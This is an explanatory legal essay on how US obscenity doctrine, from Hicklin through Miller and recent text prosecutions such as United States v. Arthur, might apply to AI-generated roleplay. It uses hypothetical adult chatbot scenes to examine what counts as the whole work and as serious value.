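# Applying Obscenity Law and Other Content Standards to AI-Generated Text and Roleplay

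## What were the existing standards built to judge?

In United States law, obscenity is a narrow class of sexual material that the First Amendment does not protect. Judges defined it in cases about pamphlets, novels, magazines and films. Legislatures, regulators and companies have added other rules on sexual content, including laws on child sexual abuse material, limits on sales to children, broadcasting rules and age ratings. People now also write romantic and sexual text with chatbots, but most of the rules predate this practice, and some apply to it more easily than others.

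Suppose an adult asks a chatbot to play Marta, a fifty-year-old innkeeper, while the user plays a traveller stranded at her inn by a snowstorm. For forty messages they talk about the stove, the closed road and Marta's late husband. Then the traveller asks whether she would like him to stay. The chatbot replies as Marta that she has not wanted anyone to stay in six years and that she is turning down the lamp, and the user types "go on".

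Nothing so far would be a problem for a court or most companies. But anyone judging the next reply must first decide whether to assess that reply alone, the scene by the lamp, the whole conversation, or the description of Marta that somebody wrote beforehand. The stretch of text to which a judge or moderator applies a rule is called the unit of assessment, and it is rarely in doubt for a novel. Other open questions are who wrote Marta's lines, who counts as their reader, and how anyone would know that the user is an adult. The phrase "go on" is harmless in itself, but here it amounts to a request for whatever comes next.

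### From Hicklin to Miller

The first influential definition of obscenity came from an English case, *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868). Parliament had passed an Obscene Publications Act in 1857 without defining obscenity. In *Hicklin*, Lord Chief Justice Cockburn held that matter was obscene if it tended to deprave and corrupt people whose minds were open to such influences and who might get hold of it. The case concerned *The Confessional Unmasked*, 76 pages of extracts from Catholic theology manuals, which an anti-Catholic society had sold by the tens of thousands. *Unmasking The Confessional Unmasked* (Mullin, 2018) describes how the pamphlet opened with dry matter on the secrecy of confession and gradually became sexually explicit. The society called it religious controversy, but that purpose was no defence under Cockburn's test because obscenity depended on the effect on a reader.

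The early obscenity test judged a book by its effect on the most susceptible readers, and an isolated passage was enough to condemn it. The test lasted in Britain until 1959. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted it in 1896, but American judges gradually weakened it. *Do You Know It When You See It?*, a note in the Texas Law Review, traces this change through the litigation over James Joyce's *Ulysses*, in which a court considered the effect of the publication as a whole, and *United States v. Levine*, in which an appeals court weighed a book's merits against its power to arouse.

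The U.S. Supreme Court discarded *Hicklin* in *Roth v. United States* (1957). Roth sold books, photographs and magazines from New York, and a jury had convicted him of mailing obscene circulars and an obscene book. The Court upheld the conviction, holding that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, but it narrowed the definition. Jurors now had to decide whether, to the average person applying the community standards of the time, "the dominant theme of the material taken as a whole" appealed to prurient interest, roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex. The Supreme Court's requirement that a work be judged in its entirety dates from this decision, though Roth's trial judge had already told the jury to ignore "detached or separate portions".

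The next major change came in *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966). The state's attorney general had brought a civil action against John Cleland's novel *Memoirs of a Woman of Pleasure* (about 1750), better known as *Fanny Hill*, under a law that allowed suits against a book by name. Five professors of English testified that the novel had literary or historical worth, and a headmaster testified that it had none. The state court found the book obscene, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Three justices set out a test with three separate elements, the last of which required the material to be "utterly without redeeming social value". Under that test, even a little literary value was enough to save a book, however offensive the rest of it was.

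Prosecutors found that element almost impossible to prove, and the Court replaced it in the test that still governs. Miller had mailed advertising brochures to people who had not asked for them, and five reached a restaurant in Newport Beach, California, where the manager opened the envelope with his mother. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973) set out three questions for a jury, and material is obscene only if the answer to all of them is yes:

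- (a) whether "the average person, applying contemporary community standards" would conclude that the work, "taken as a whole, appeals to the prurient interest";
- (b) whether it "depicts or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct" of a kind that the applicable state law specifically defines;
- (c) whether it, "taken as a whole, lacks serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value".

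The phrase "taken as a whole" appears in (a) and (c) but not in (b). The community whose standards apply need not be the nation. In a passage reprinted in the casebook chapter *Unprotected Categories*, Chief Justice Burger wrote that Maine and Mississippi need not accept public displays that Las Vegas or New York City tolerates.

*Miller* left open whether community standards also determine a work's value. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that they do not. Jurors apply community standards to prurient appeal and patent offensiveness, but for serious value they must decide whether a reasonable person would find it in the work, and a work can pass even if only a minority of the population sees any value there. Justice Scalia joined the ruling but doubted that anyone could assess literary or artistic value objectively, since accomplished people had found literature in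 Dada and art in a soup can. Earlier rulings gave his doubt some support. *Do You Know It When You See It?* reports that judges found the Swedish film *I Am Curious (Yellow)* obscene in about half of the jurisdictions where it played, even under the more lenient test that preceded *Miller*.

### The neighbouring categories

Most pornography is not obscene, and adults may lawfully possess it, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Obscenity and Pornography* explains. Several other sets of rules exist alongside obscenity law, each with its own reason.

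The law on child sexual abuse material, which American statutes call child pornography, protects the child who appears in it. Paul Ferber, a Manhattan bookseller, sold two films to an undercover officer. A jury acquitted him of promoting an obscene performance but convicted him over the same films under a law that required no proof of obscenity, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *New York v. Ferber* (1982). The Court upheld that law. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *New York v. Ferber*, it reasoned that such films are a permanent record of the abuse and that circulating them adds to the harm. The category covers material that "visually depicts" sexual conduct by children. Many later offences use the phrase "visual depiction", which likewise limits them to pictures, video and similar images.

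Material that is "harmful to minors" is sexual material that adults may have and children may not. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), about a Long Island shopkeeper who sold "girlie" magazines to a sixteen-year-old boy. The magazines were not obscene for adults, so whether the sale was lawful depended on the buyer's age. New York had rewritten each part of the obscenity test of the day for readers under seventeen, so that a court considered whether material appealed to the prurient interest of minors, offended adult views of what suits minors, and lacked importance for minors. The Court accepted this because parents are entitled to the law's help in raising children and the state has its own interest in children's welfare.

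Broadcast indecency is a looser standard than obscenity, and it was established in a case about spoken words. A radio station aired a comic monologue called "Filthy Words" one afternoon, and a father who heard it while driving with his young son complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978) held that language can be indecent without any prurient appeal. Broadcasting gets less protection than other media because it enters the home, where people cannot entirely avoid it, and because children can easily tune in. The FCC's *Obscenity, Indecency and Profanity* (2011) explains that stations may never air obscene programmes, but that indecent ones are banned only during certain hours.

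Age ratings for films and games are mainly meant to help parents choose. A rating board looks at a finished product and describes it. The American games board tells buyers that it does not rate online interactions between players, the part of a game that most resembles a chat.

Obscenity law covers writing as well as pictures, so chatbots are not awkward for it simply because they produce text. *Hicklin* concerned a printed tract, Roth's convictions included one for a book, and the Massachusetts statute behind the *Fanny Hill* case was about books and other printed matter. The California law in *Miller* began its list of covered matter with "any book, magazine, newspaper, or other printed or written material", and the *Miller* test itself applies to a work that "depicts or describes" sexual conduct. Courts have upheld convictions for words alone. *Miller* and *Ginsberg* involved pictures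 because that is what those two defendants happened to sell.

The assumption is much closer to the truth for other standards. The definition in *Ferber* is explicitly visual, and film ratings were developed to judge what appears on a screen. Much platform moderation also started with images. One of its standard tools compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded picture with the fingerprints of pictures that reviewers have already identified as abuse material. A newly written sentence has no earlier copy to match. A chatbot's output therefore falls outside some rules because it is text. Obscenity law has dealt with text before, and the difficulty there comes from how a roleplay is made.

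### How a chatbot produces a roleplay

An interactive roleplay is a continuing exchange in which a user and a model each speak or act as characters. The Marta conversation is also first-person roleplay, because the model speaks as a character addressing the user. A chatbot that narrated a story about an innkeeper and her guest would be closer to writing ordinary fiction.

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes how probable each possible next token is given the text so far, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The model does not itself retain the conversation between turns (individual messages from the user or the model), so at every turn the software assembles a single document for the model to continue. The document typically begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, for example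 that the service is for adults and that characters should stay in role. Next comes a description of the character Marta, who is fifty, widowed and dry in her humour. The company, the user or a stranger who shared the character with others may have written this description. The conversation history follows, containing the earlier turns of the session (one continuous conversation), and the document ends with the new message, "go on". The model continues the document with a plausible next speech for Marta, the software adds it to the history, and the cycle repeats.

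Many services also run a moderation classifier, a program that labels text by category or severity, over the user's message, the reply or both.

With this design, a user who asks for the reply again will probably get a different one. Some services let the user rewrite Marta's last speech and carry on as though the model had generated it. A model can take in only so much text at once, so in a very long session the software drops or summarises the oldest turns. If the user said at turn 3 that both characters were adults, that statement may be missing from the document by turn 400.

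### What the tests take for granted

Every court in the cases above had a fixed work to judge. In the *Fanny Hill* case, which concerned a printed novel, the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that there was "no uncertainty as to the content of the material challenged". *Do You Know It When You See It?* reports that a federal appeals court found the film *Deep Throat* obscene partly because sexual scenes dominated the "running time". That proportion can only be measured against a total length. The Marta session has no fixed end, and one more evening of talk about the road would change the proportion. A saved transcript does give a court something stable to read, so the difficulty is less with evidence than with deciding where the work starts and stops.

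Chatbot text also lacks an identifiable author, but this matters less than it might seem, because courts can convict sellers without finding the writer or photographer. Ferber, Ginsberg and the attendants in *Pope* were all sellers. Authorship matters more when someone argues for a work's value. One of the professors who defended *Fanny Hill* explained what Cleland was doing with the moral standards of Samuel Richardson's novels. Marta's speeches come from the user's prompts, a character description, a developer's instructions and a model's training, so it is hard to say whose literary purpose an expert would describe. The California statute also punished only those who distributed obscene matter "knowingly", and the sellers had stock they could inspect, which a chatbot company does not.

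The audience is also different. Roth's trial judge told jurors to consider the effect on "all those whom it is likely to reach". Marta's reply reaches one person, who asked for it and wrote half of what led up to it. That is nearly the reverse of *Pacifica*, which concerned listeners who had not chosen what they heard. *Ginsberg* is closer, but a shopkeeper could see the boy he was selling to, while a chatbot usually can't see its user.

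Existing standards assume that the text exists before anyone judges it, and this is the hardest of their assumptions to keep for AI-generated text. Massachusetts gave notice in a Boston newspaper once a week for two weeks before a court heard the case against a book. The FCC could review "completed broadcasts" but had no power to edit them in advance. In the text of his *Miller* dissent reprinted in *Unprotected Categories*, Justice Douglas argued that no criminal prosecution should stand until a civil court had condemned the particular work. A chatbot has to answer "go on" within seconds, so a rule can shape the answer only through training or instructions before the answer exists, or through a filter just before the user sees it. The filter is closest to the old procedure because it examines finished words, but those words are a single turn in a scene that the user and the model are still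 writing.

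## Can words alone be obscene?

Under United States law, a text with no pictures can be obscene, and federal judges have sent people to prison for distributing such texts. Convictions are rare, and most recent ones concern writing about the sexual abuse of children.

### A book without pictures

In May 1969 an undercover police officer entered the Peek-A-Boo Bookstore, an adult bookshop in Los Angeles, and asked for "good sexy books". The owner, Kaplan, read him a sample paragraph and sold him *Suite 69*, which had a plain cover and no illustrations. At Kaplan's trial, the jury heard the entire book read aloud. A vice-squad officer testified as an expert that it went well beyond what Californians tolerated, and the jury convicted Kaplan of a misdemeanour.

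In *Kaplan v. California* (1973), issued on the same day as *Miller*, five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that words alone can be obscene. *Roth* had put obscenity outside the First Amendment without distinguishing between media, and Chief Justice Burger wrote that obscenity could take the form of conduct, pictures of conduct, or written and spoken descriptions of it. He described the book at issue, *Suite 69*, as a series of sexual descriptions with hardly any plot, the same wherever a reader opened it. However, the Court vacated the judgment against Kaplan and sent the case back so that the California court could review the state's statute under the new *Miller* test.

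Burger also cautioned that books have "a different and preferred place in our hierarchy of values". In a footnote, he added that the Court had "always rigorously scrutinized judgments involving books" and had regularly reversed convictions, citing more than a dozen cases. Since *Roth*, the justices had held books obscene in only one case, *Mishkin v. New York* (1966), and most of those books had pictures.

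One of Burger's reasons for letting states control such books applies poorly to chatbots. He wrote that a book has "a continuing life" because people pass it from hand to hand and it may reach the young. A chatbot's reply goes to one user and may go no further. But Burger's conclusion that words alone can be obscene did not depend on circulation, so a company could not use that difference to argue that text is exempt.

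### From books to emails

The main federal statute on obscene text is section 1462 of Title 18 of the United States Code. It prohibits moving obscene matter between states or countries, including through an "interactive computer service", and it lists "book", "letter" and "writing" alongside pictures and films. It also punishes anyone who knowingly receives such matter.

A jury convicted Dwight Whorley on 74 counts. Most concerned cartoons and photographs, but 20 concerned text-only emails that described the sexual abuse of children. Whorley argued that text alone could not be obscene. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *United States v. Whorley* (2008), reasoning that the definition of obscenity had never depended on "the form or medium of expression". The judges relied on *Kaplan*, although they wrongly wrote that the Supreme Court had affirmed Kaplan's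 conviction.

The emails in *United States v. Whorley* resemble roleplay more closely than a novel does, since adults wrote them to one another. When the court refused to rehear the case in 2009, Judge Gregory dissented, stressing that the emails were purely textual and that Whorley had been discussing "personal and private fantasies" with consenting adults.

### The Mr. Double case

The fullest recent treatment of obscene text is *United States v. Arthur* (2022), decided by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. From the 1990s until 2019, Thomas Alan Arthur ran a website called Mr. Double, which held over 25,000 erotic stories by several thousand authors. Many of the stories described the rape, murder or sexual abuse of children. Some were free, but full access required a paid subscription. Authors could add a profile picture.

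A jury convicted Arthur on nine counts. Five rested on five stories that other people had written. A sixth count concerned the business as a whole, and prosecutors supported it partly with two stories by Arthur himself. The other three counts rested on drawings that authors had used as profile pictures. The prosecutors needed different statutes for the stories and the drawings:

| Section of Title 18 | What it covers | Can it reach words alone? | Counts against Arthur | Maximum prison term per count |
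|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1462 | Moving obscene matter between states or countries, including online, or knowingly receiving it | Yes | Five (stories) | 5 years |
| 1466 | Engaging in the business of selling or transferring obscene matter | Yes | One (the business) | 5 years |
| 1466A(a)(1) | Producing, distributing, receiving, or possessing with intent to distribute an obscene visual depiction of a minor | No | Three (drawings) | 20 years |

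Section 1466A covers "a visual depiction of any kind", including drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings, even if the minor depicted does not exist. A written story, however detailed, falls outside both that section and the federal definition of child pornography because they cover only visual depictions.

The split had a large effect on Arthur's sentence. The trial judge gave him 240 months for one of the drawings and 60 months for each of four stories, to run consecutively, and made the remaining terms concurrent. The total was 480 months, or forty years, half of it for the one drawing.

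### How the judges applied the Miller test

Appeals judges normally defer to a jury on the facts, but in obscenity cases they must examine the material themselves. The three judges in *Arthur* did so with little help. They noted that neither side had developed much argument on prurient appeal or patent offensiveness, and that they had no expert opinion on any part of the test. They nevertheless found all the charged stories obscene:

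- On prurient appeal, the stories depicted violent sexual acts "and almost nothing else", and their authors clearly intended that appeal.
- On patent offensiveness, the stories described in detail the repeated and prolonged rape and torture of children, some of them infants.
- On serious value, Arthur had compared the stories to *Lolita* and *The Color Purple*. The judges replied with Burger's phrase about *Suite 69*, that there was "only the most tenuous 'plot'", and found that the stories portrayed sexual conduct for its own sake.

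The judges upheld the six counts that rested on text and two of the three that rested on drawings. They reversed the count for the third drawing, a simple black-and-white sketch of an adolescent alone, because they did not find it patently offensive. It had little detail and showed no force or violence, whereas the other two were detailed colour drawings of younger children being abused. The government had argued that any drawing of an adolescent in the same kind of conduct was a felony, but the judges called this "untenable" because the *Miller* test depends on the facts of each item. The reversed count carried the 240-month sentence, so they sent the case back for resentencing.

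Words therefore received no special leniency under the *Miller* test. Every charged story was found obscene, and the only item found not obscene was a picture. The shorter maximum prison terms for Arthur's text counts came from the statutes.

At oral argument, the government told the judges that all users of Arthur's site, a group the opinion estimated at "thousands, if not millions, of people", risked felony charges for possessing obscene material. It also said that the only limit on the statutes' reach was the judges' own review of the material. The judges did not endorse the claim about users, but noted it in a footnote as a reason to take their review more seriously. The claim is doubtful for someone who merely keeps a text at home, because *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects private possession of obscene matter there. It is stronger for someone who downloads a text, because the Fourth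 Circuit held in *Whorley* that *Stanley* gives nobody a right to receive obscene matter through a computer service.

### The missing expert

Arthur's whole defence was that the material had serious value, and he had one witness, David Ley, a clinical psychologist and sex therapist. The judge excluded Ley minutes before the trial began, reasoning that he had no degree in art or literature, did not specialise in depictions of child abuse, and used unreliable methods. Ley had compared the stories and drawings with recognised works and cited published studies on clinical uses of written accounts of sexual abuse.

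All three judges on the Fifth Circuit panel found the exclusion wrong. They reasoned that an expert can qualify through experience, and that comparing a disputed work with accepted literature is a sensible way to judge whether a reasonable person would see value in it. They disagreed about whether the error was harmless. Two judges held that it was, because the stories were so far from *Lolita* that no comparison could have persuaded a jury. These two added that a study of such stories may have scientific value without giving the stories any.

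Judge Dennis dissented on this point and would have ordered a new trial on the eight remaining counts. The government had offered no evidence on value except the material itself, so Arthur had nobody to cross-examine about it and could answer only through his expert. Dennis also thought ordinary jurors would be unlikely to guess the benefit Ley meant to describe, that such writing might help treat some people and make them less likely to abuse children. Arthur's lawyer, Lane Haygood, wrote in a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to the Supreme Court that when the defence tried to ask a government agent how the stories differed from *Lolita*, the trial judge ruled the question irrelevant.

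Dennis has the better argument on fair procedure. The majority may well have been right about what the jury would have done, but they reached that view without hearing both sides on value, the element that separates an obscene book from a lawful one. *Arthur* is therefore good authority that text can be obscene, but weaker authority on how much value a text needs to be lawful.

### Why such cases are rare

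An earlier text case involved the website Red Rose Stories. Its owner, Karen Fletcher of Donora, Pennsylvania, wrote most of its stories, which described the abuse and murder of children. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Donora Woman Charged with Distributing Obscene Matter on the Internet* (2006) announced six counts under section 1462. The Department of Justice's *Pennsylvania Woman Pleads Guilty and Is Sentenced on Obscenity Charges* (2008) reports that Fletcher admitted all six and received five years' probation, the first six months in home detention, and a $1,000 fine. Hilden's *A Plea Is Entered in an Obscenity Prosecution* (2008) reports that the site had 29 subscribers, who paid $10 each, and that Fletcher described herself as a survivor of abuse who wrote the stories as therapy. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether the stories were obscene.

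Another case shows how reluctant some judges are to punish writing. Frank McCoy of Minnesota had published online more than 200 stories about child abuse. In 2005 the government asked for a warrant to search his home, and two federal judges in Minnesota refused, according to a later opinion by the District Court, M.D. Georgia, in *United States v. McCoy*. The first judge was unwilling to join an "effort to criminalize the written word". The second gave four grounds: community standards had changed greatly since 1973, the investigator had requested the stories by email, the stories carried warnings, and they were fiction. Neither judge found probable cause, which is all a search warrant requires and is a much lower standard than proof at trial.

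Judges in Texas and Georgia granted warrants in the same investigation. The government prosecuted McCoy in Georgia, where an agent had downloaded the stories. The chair of a university English department testified that the stories had serious literary value, on a narrow definition of it, but a judge sitting without a jury convicted him. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. McCoy* (2015), holding that the stories themselves were the best evidence of whether they had value. The Fourth Circuit upheld a conviction over a prison letter in *United States v. Miller* (2025), which is unrelated to the 1973 *Miller* case.

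Techdirt's *Court Finds Fantasy Stories Obscene*, a report on McCoy's conviction, called obscenity prosecutions of purely written fiction "very rare". They are probably rare partly because appeals judges decide for themselves whether a work is obscene, which makes a jury's verdict less secure than usual. Another likely reason is that prosecutors can bring easier or more serious charges when a defendant has pictures. Since *Ferber*, they have not had to prove obscenity if a picture shows the abuse of a real child, and the maximum prison term for an obscene drawing of a child is four times the maximum for an obscene story.

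Prosecutors' priorities also affect whether they bring obscenity cases. *A War over Words* (Calvert and Richards, 2008), a study of the Red Rose prosecution, begins with newspaper reports about nine U.S. attorneys whom the Bush administration had dismissed. At least two had lost their posts partly because they were unwilling to bring obscenity cases.

Changed tastes may explain the most. *Suite 69* depicted "almost every conceivable variety of sexual contact" but nothing more unusual, and a great deal of adult erotica with just as little plot is now sold openly. *Kaplan* remains good law, so a prosecutor could in theory charge someone for selling it. But a jury would have to find that it offends today's community standards, and the Fifth Circuit cited scholars who observe that vast quantities of material courts would once have suppressed are now available. In practice, the safety of ordinary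 erotica therefore depends more on jurors' attitudes and prosecutors' choices than on any rule that protects text.

Those choices could change. *The Myth Revisited* (2026), an article in the Harvard Journal of Sports & Entertainment Law that catalogues obscenity cases, concludes that obscenity law may be due for a revival. It cites calls to enforce the Comstock Act, a nineteenth-century law against mailing obscene matter, and Project 2025, a conservative policy plan that urges federal action against all pornography.

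### AI-generated text

As of early December 2026, no one in the United States is known to have been charged with obscenity over AI-generated text. The prosecutions involving AI concern images. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that James Strahler, an Ohio man who used dozens of AI platforms, pleaded guilty to several crimes, including producing obscene "visual representations" of child sexual abuse. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), the government alleges that Steven Anderegg used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make realistic images of children. It charged him under section 1466A.

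The absence of a case over AI-generated text does not make such text immune. Section 1462 covers any obscene "writing" sent through a computer service and does not require that a person wrote it, and Arthur's convictions included five for stories that other people wrote. The reasons text cases are rare in general also apply to AI-generated text, and a private chat is less likely than a public website to come to an investigator's attention.

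A company that runs a chatbot therefore can't assume that text is exempt from obscenity law. Still, the writing that led to convictions in *Arthur*, *McCoy* and the Red Rose case was extreme. It described the rape and torture of children at length and did little else. The conversation with Marta, the innkeeper, is far less extreme, and would remain so even if the scene by the lamp became explicit.

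Most company policies forbid far more than this. A ban on all sexual writing about minors covers passages in *Lolita* and *The Color Purple*, the novels that the Fifth Circuit contrasted with the stories on Arthur's site. A ban on explicit scenes between adults covers a kind of writing that none of those three prosecutions was about. A chatbot that follows such rules will refuse to continue a scene long before the text could support an obscenity conviction.

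## What counts as the whole work, and as serious value, in a conversation?

Jurors must judge prurient appeal and serious value by the work "taken as a whole", so they must first decide where the work begins and ends. A single reply could be patently offensive by itself, but that alone would not make it obscene. The verdict on a chatbot conversation may therefore depend on how much of the conversation the jury treats as the work.

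No American court is known to have made that choice for a conversation with a chatbot. Judges have made similar choices for newspapers, magazines, websites and a private letter.

### Newspapers, magazines and websites

Kois published *Kaleidoscope*, an underground newspaper in Wisconsin. In May 1968 it reported that police had arrested one of its photographers for possessing obscene material. Kois printed two small pictures of a naked couple embracing beside the article, which described them as similar to the ones police had seized. An August issue carried eleven poems across two pages, including a frank account of intercourse called "Sex Poem". A state court sentenced Kois to two consecutive one-year terms and fined him $2,000.

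In *Kois v. Wisconsin* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed two convictions, one over pictures and one over a poem, both printed in a newspaper. The Court found the pictures relevant to a genuine news article. A token gesture would not have been enough, since the Court wrote that a quotation from Voltaire on a book's flyleaf would not "constitutionally redeem an otherwise obscene publication". It judged the poem partly by its place among ten other poems. In both instances, the Court considered how the sexual material related to the article or poems around it, and did not weigh the entire newspaper.

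A person who takes a passage out of context can lose the protection of having the work judged as a whole. The defendant in *Kahm v. United States* mailed selected sexual extracts on their own, and the judges assessed them in that form. They wrote that they would have faced a different problem if he had mailed the whole novel *Peyton Place*. By the same reasoning, if a user posts only the most explicit page of a long roleplay on a forum, that page is probably the whole work.

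Magazines gave judges more trouble because their contents are largely unrelated. In 1977 Hinson McAuliffe, a prosecutor in Fulton County, Georgia, sent investigators to newsstands and drugstores to arrest people selling sexual magazines, and the publishers sued him. Part of the dispute was whether the January 1978 issues of *Playboy*, *Penthouse* and *Oui* were obscene. McAuliffe argued that a magazine is a "volume" containing many works, so a court should judge each article and each set of photographs separately.

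In *Penthouse International, Ltd. v. Hinson McAuliffe* (1980), the Fifth Circuit treated each issue of a magazine as one work. The judges accepted that a magazine holds together less tightly than a novel, but reasoned that its editorial policy sets a boundary for everything in it. They made an exception for shams, such as a Bible with obscene items inserted between its books.

The judges then found *Penthouse* and *Oui* obscene and *Playboy* not. All three issues contained serious articles as well as material the judges thought would have been obscene by itself. *Playboy*'s interview with Jean-Paul Sartre and its other good writing were enough to save it. *Penthouse* had political journalism and a record of press awards, but the judges decided, in what they called a close case, that these did not outweigh its photographs and its readers' explicit letters. They gave no formula for weighing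 the serious material against the rest.

Judge Clark agreed with the result but complained that no one could tell how the rule would apply. He wondered whether one brilliant article on the arts could outweigh explicit pictures of a couple having sex. He wanted courts to judge separately any segment that was "totally independent" of the rest of a publication. This would matter a great deal for a miscellany but very little for a story, because a scene is seldom independent of the story it belongs to.

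The question of what counts as the whole work arose again with websites. The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 penalised commercial websites that gave minors access to material harmful to them, and it defined such material using the phrase "as a whole" from *Miller*. When the law first reached the Supreme Court, Justice Kennedy pointed out that the whole could be a single image, a page, a site of many pages, or a set of linked sites.

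In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Third Circuit read the law as choosing the smallest of these. Congress had listed "any communication, picture, image file, article" and so on, and the court took this to mean that each item was a whole by itself. It held that this rule violates the First Amendment because it removes context. For example, a sexual image in a collection of Renaissance art might have no prurient appeal to minors, but a court applying this law would have to judge the image without the collection. The Third Circuit quoted an earlier Supreme Court ruling that a work's artistic merit "does not depend on the presence of a single explicit scene".

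The 2003 ruling is good authority against judging fragments, but the judges did not choose among the larger units Kennedy had raised. The government maintained that the act did require people to view material in context. The Third Circuit's *American Civil Liberties Union v. Mukasey* recounts that the government took the 2003 ruling to the Supreme Court. In 2004 the justices kept the law blocked without answering Kennedy's question, because filtering software might protect children while restricting adults' speech less.

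### The letter from prison

*Kaleidoscope*, *Penthouse* and the websites all addressed the public, but first-person roleplay addresses one person as "you". The closest precedent for that is a private letter.

Darrin Miller, who has no connection with *Miller v. California*, was thirty-eight and in a West Virginia prison when he sent his fourteen-year-old adopted sister a letter describing in graphic detail sexual acts he imagined between them. Prosecutors charged him under section 1470 of Title 18, which prohibits knowingly sending obscene matter to someone the sender knows is under sixteen. He admitted every element of the crime except that the letter was obscene.

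The letter did not mention that its writer and reader were siblings or give their age difference. Darrin Miller asked the trial judge to keep the relationship from the jury, and the judge excluded the evidence as unfairly prejudicial. The government appealed before trial.

The Fourth Circuit reversed that decision in March 2023, in *United States of America v. Darrin Alonzo Miller*. The judges gave two main reasons for letting the jury hear the evidence. It showed how Miller knew the girl's age, and it could help jurors decide whether the letter appealed to a shameful interest in sex, given the taboo against incest. Miller had objected that obscenity depends on the work itself. The judges replied that a jury must consider the work as a whole, and that for this letter "the 'whole' necessarily includes Miller's relationship to the recipient".

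A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to thirty-seven months, to run alongside his state sentence. He appealed again, arguing that his words were no more explicit than the lyrics of some well-known songs. He also argued that the jury must have relied on facts from outside the letter, and that it was a mistake to count the recipient's age toward obscenity because age was already a separate element of the crime.

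The Fourth Circuit rejected all of these arguments in *United States v. Darrin Miller* (2025). The letter used "I", "me", "my", "you" and "your", and imagined the girl saying the sender's first name. In a private letter those words refer to the sender and the recipient, so anyone who knows who the two people are knows that the letter describes incest between a man and a fourteen-year-old. On this reasoning, the relationship was part of what the words meant. The judges based their decision on the combination of the vulgar language, the specific acts described, and the relationship between the people. They did not decide whether vulgar words alone could ever be enough.

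The 2025 opinion contains the fuller reasoning but is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts in the circuit. The 2023 opinion is published and binding, but the judges limited their statement about the "whole" to "the specific circumstances of this case". That opinion settled a dispute over evidence, and *Case Summaries* (Dixon, 2023) classifies it that way.

#### How far the reasoning applies to a chatbot

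A chatbot has no age or family, so nothing on its side of a conversation corresponds to Darrin Miller's age or his kinship with the girl. But if a fourteen-year-old user chats under their own name and a character describes sexual acts with "you", the word refers to a real child, as it did in the letter. A jury could reasonably treat the child's age as part of the whole work even if nobody mentioned it during the session. To convict under section 1470, prosecutors would still have to prove that the defendant knew the recipient was under sixteen.

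When adults roleplay, "I" and "you" refer to characters. If Marta the innkeeper says that she is turning down the lamp, the character description that someone wrote beforehand establishes who "she" is. The user may never have seen that description, and a saved transcript may not include it. The Fourth Circuit's reasoning would support showing the description to a jury because, like the correspondents' identities in the letter, it tells a reader who is speaking and to whom.

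A court could decline to extend the case this way, though. Darrin Miller wrote to a real girl about what he wanted to do with her, and the judges in the 2023 ruling called the letter predatory. A description of an invented innkeeper is much weaker context. The reasoning can also help a defendant, because the judges wrote in the 2025 opinion that the same explicit words have a different legal status when they describe two unrelated, consenting adults.

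The case therefore solidly supports the idea that the "whole" can include facts outside the text, but it offers little support for treating the relationship between a user and a chatbot as one of those facts.

### A 200-turn example

Suppose a user plays Ilse, an exiled mapmaker, and a chatbot plays Corvin, the captain of a river barge. Both characters are adults. Over 200 turns they carry a stolen royal seal through a flooded kingdom. At turn 121 they shelter in a mill. The scene there lasts 20 turns, 12 of them sexually explicit. At turn 150 Ilse discovers that Corvin copied her map while she slept at the mill.

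| Unit of assessment | Explicit turns | Share | How the *Miller* test would probably apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| One explicit turn | 1 of 1 | 100% | The turn contains little except sexual conduct, so prurient appeal is easy to find and serious value is hard to find |
| The mill scene | 12 of 20 | 60% | Much depends on the other eight turns and on whether the jury may consider the later betrayal |
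| The session | 12 of 200 | 6% | The scene is one episode in an adventure story and affects its plot |
| The whole service | Unknown | Unknown | Thousands of unrelated conversations give a jury no common work to judge |

The percentages don't decide the matter, because they depend on what one counts. If the explicit turns run to 300 words each and the others to 40, those 12 turns make up 6% of the turns but about 32% of the words. The service-wide figure is an even worse guide. Adding a thousand sessions of the same length with nothing explicit in them would lower the share of explicit turns to about 0.006%, even though Ilse's story would be the same.

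Courts have not treated any share of explicit text as automatically safe or automatically obscene. The Fifth Circuit pointed to the Supreme Court's *Ginzburg v. United States* (1966), in which the trial judge had found only four of a magazine's fifteen articles offensive but still held the magazine obscene. (The way Ginzburg advertised his publications also counted against him.) The Fifth Circuit judges would also have condemned explicit material inserted between the books of the Bible, even though it would be a small fraction of the total. Quantity is still evidence, and *Playboy* avoided being held obscene partly because it contained good writing in "significant proportions".

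The scene's connection to the rest of the story matters more than its share of the turns. Corvin's betrayal at turn 150 has force because Ilse trusted him at the mill. Suppose instead that the story has no map and no betrayal, and that in the other 180 turns the two characters only remark that the river is wide. The explicit share is still 6%, but a jury could disregard those turns as padding, like the Voltaire quotation in *Kois*.

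#### Choosing among the units

A single turn is too small a unit for a court, and a law that judged each reply alone would repeat the defect that the Third Circuit found in the Child Online Protection Act. A whole service is too large. Its system prompt is a general instruction given before any of the conversations exist, so it doesn't unite them the way a magazine's editors unite an issue by choosing every item in it. In *Arthur*, the Fifth Circuit judged each charged story separately and never treated the site's 25,000 stories as one work. A character is also a poor unit, because a thousand users may each talk to Corvin and their stories may have nothing else in common.

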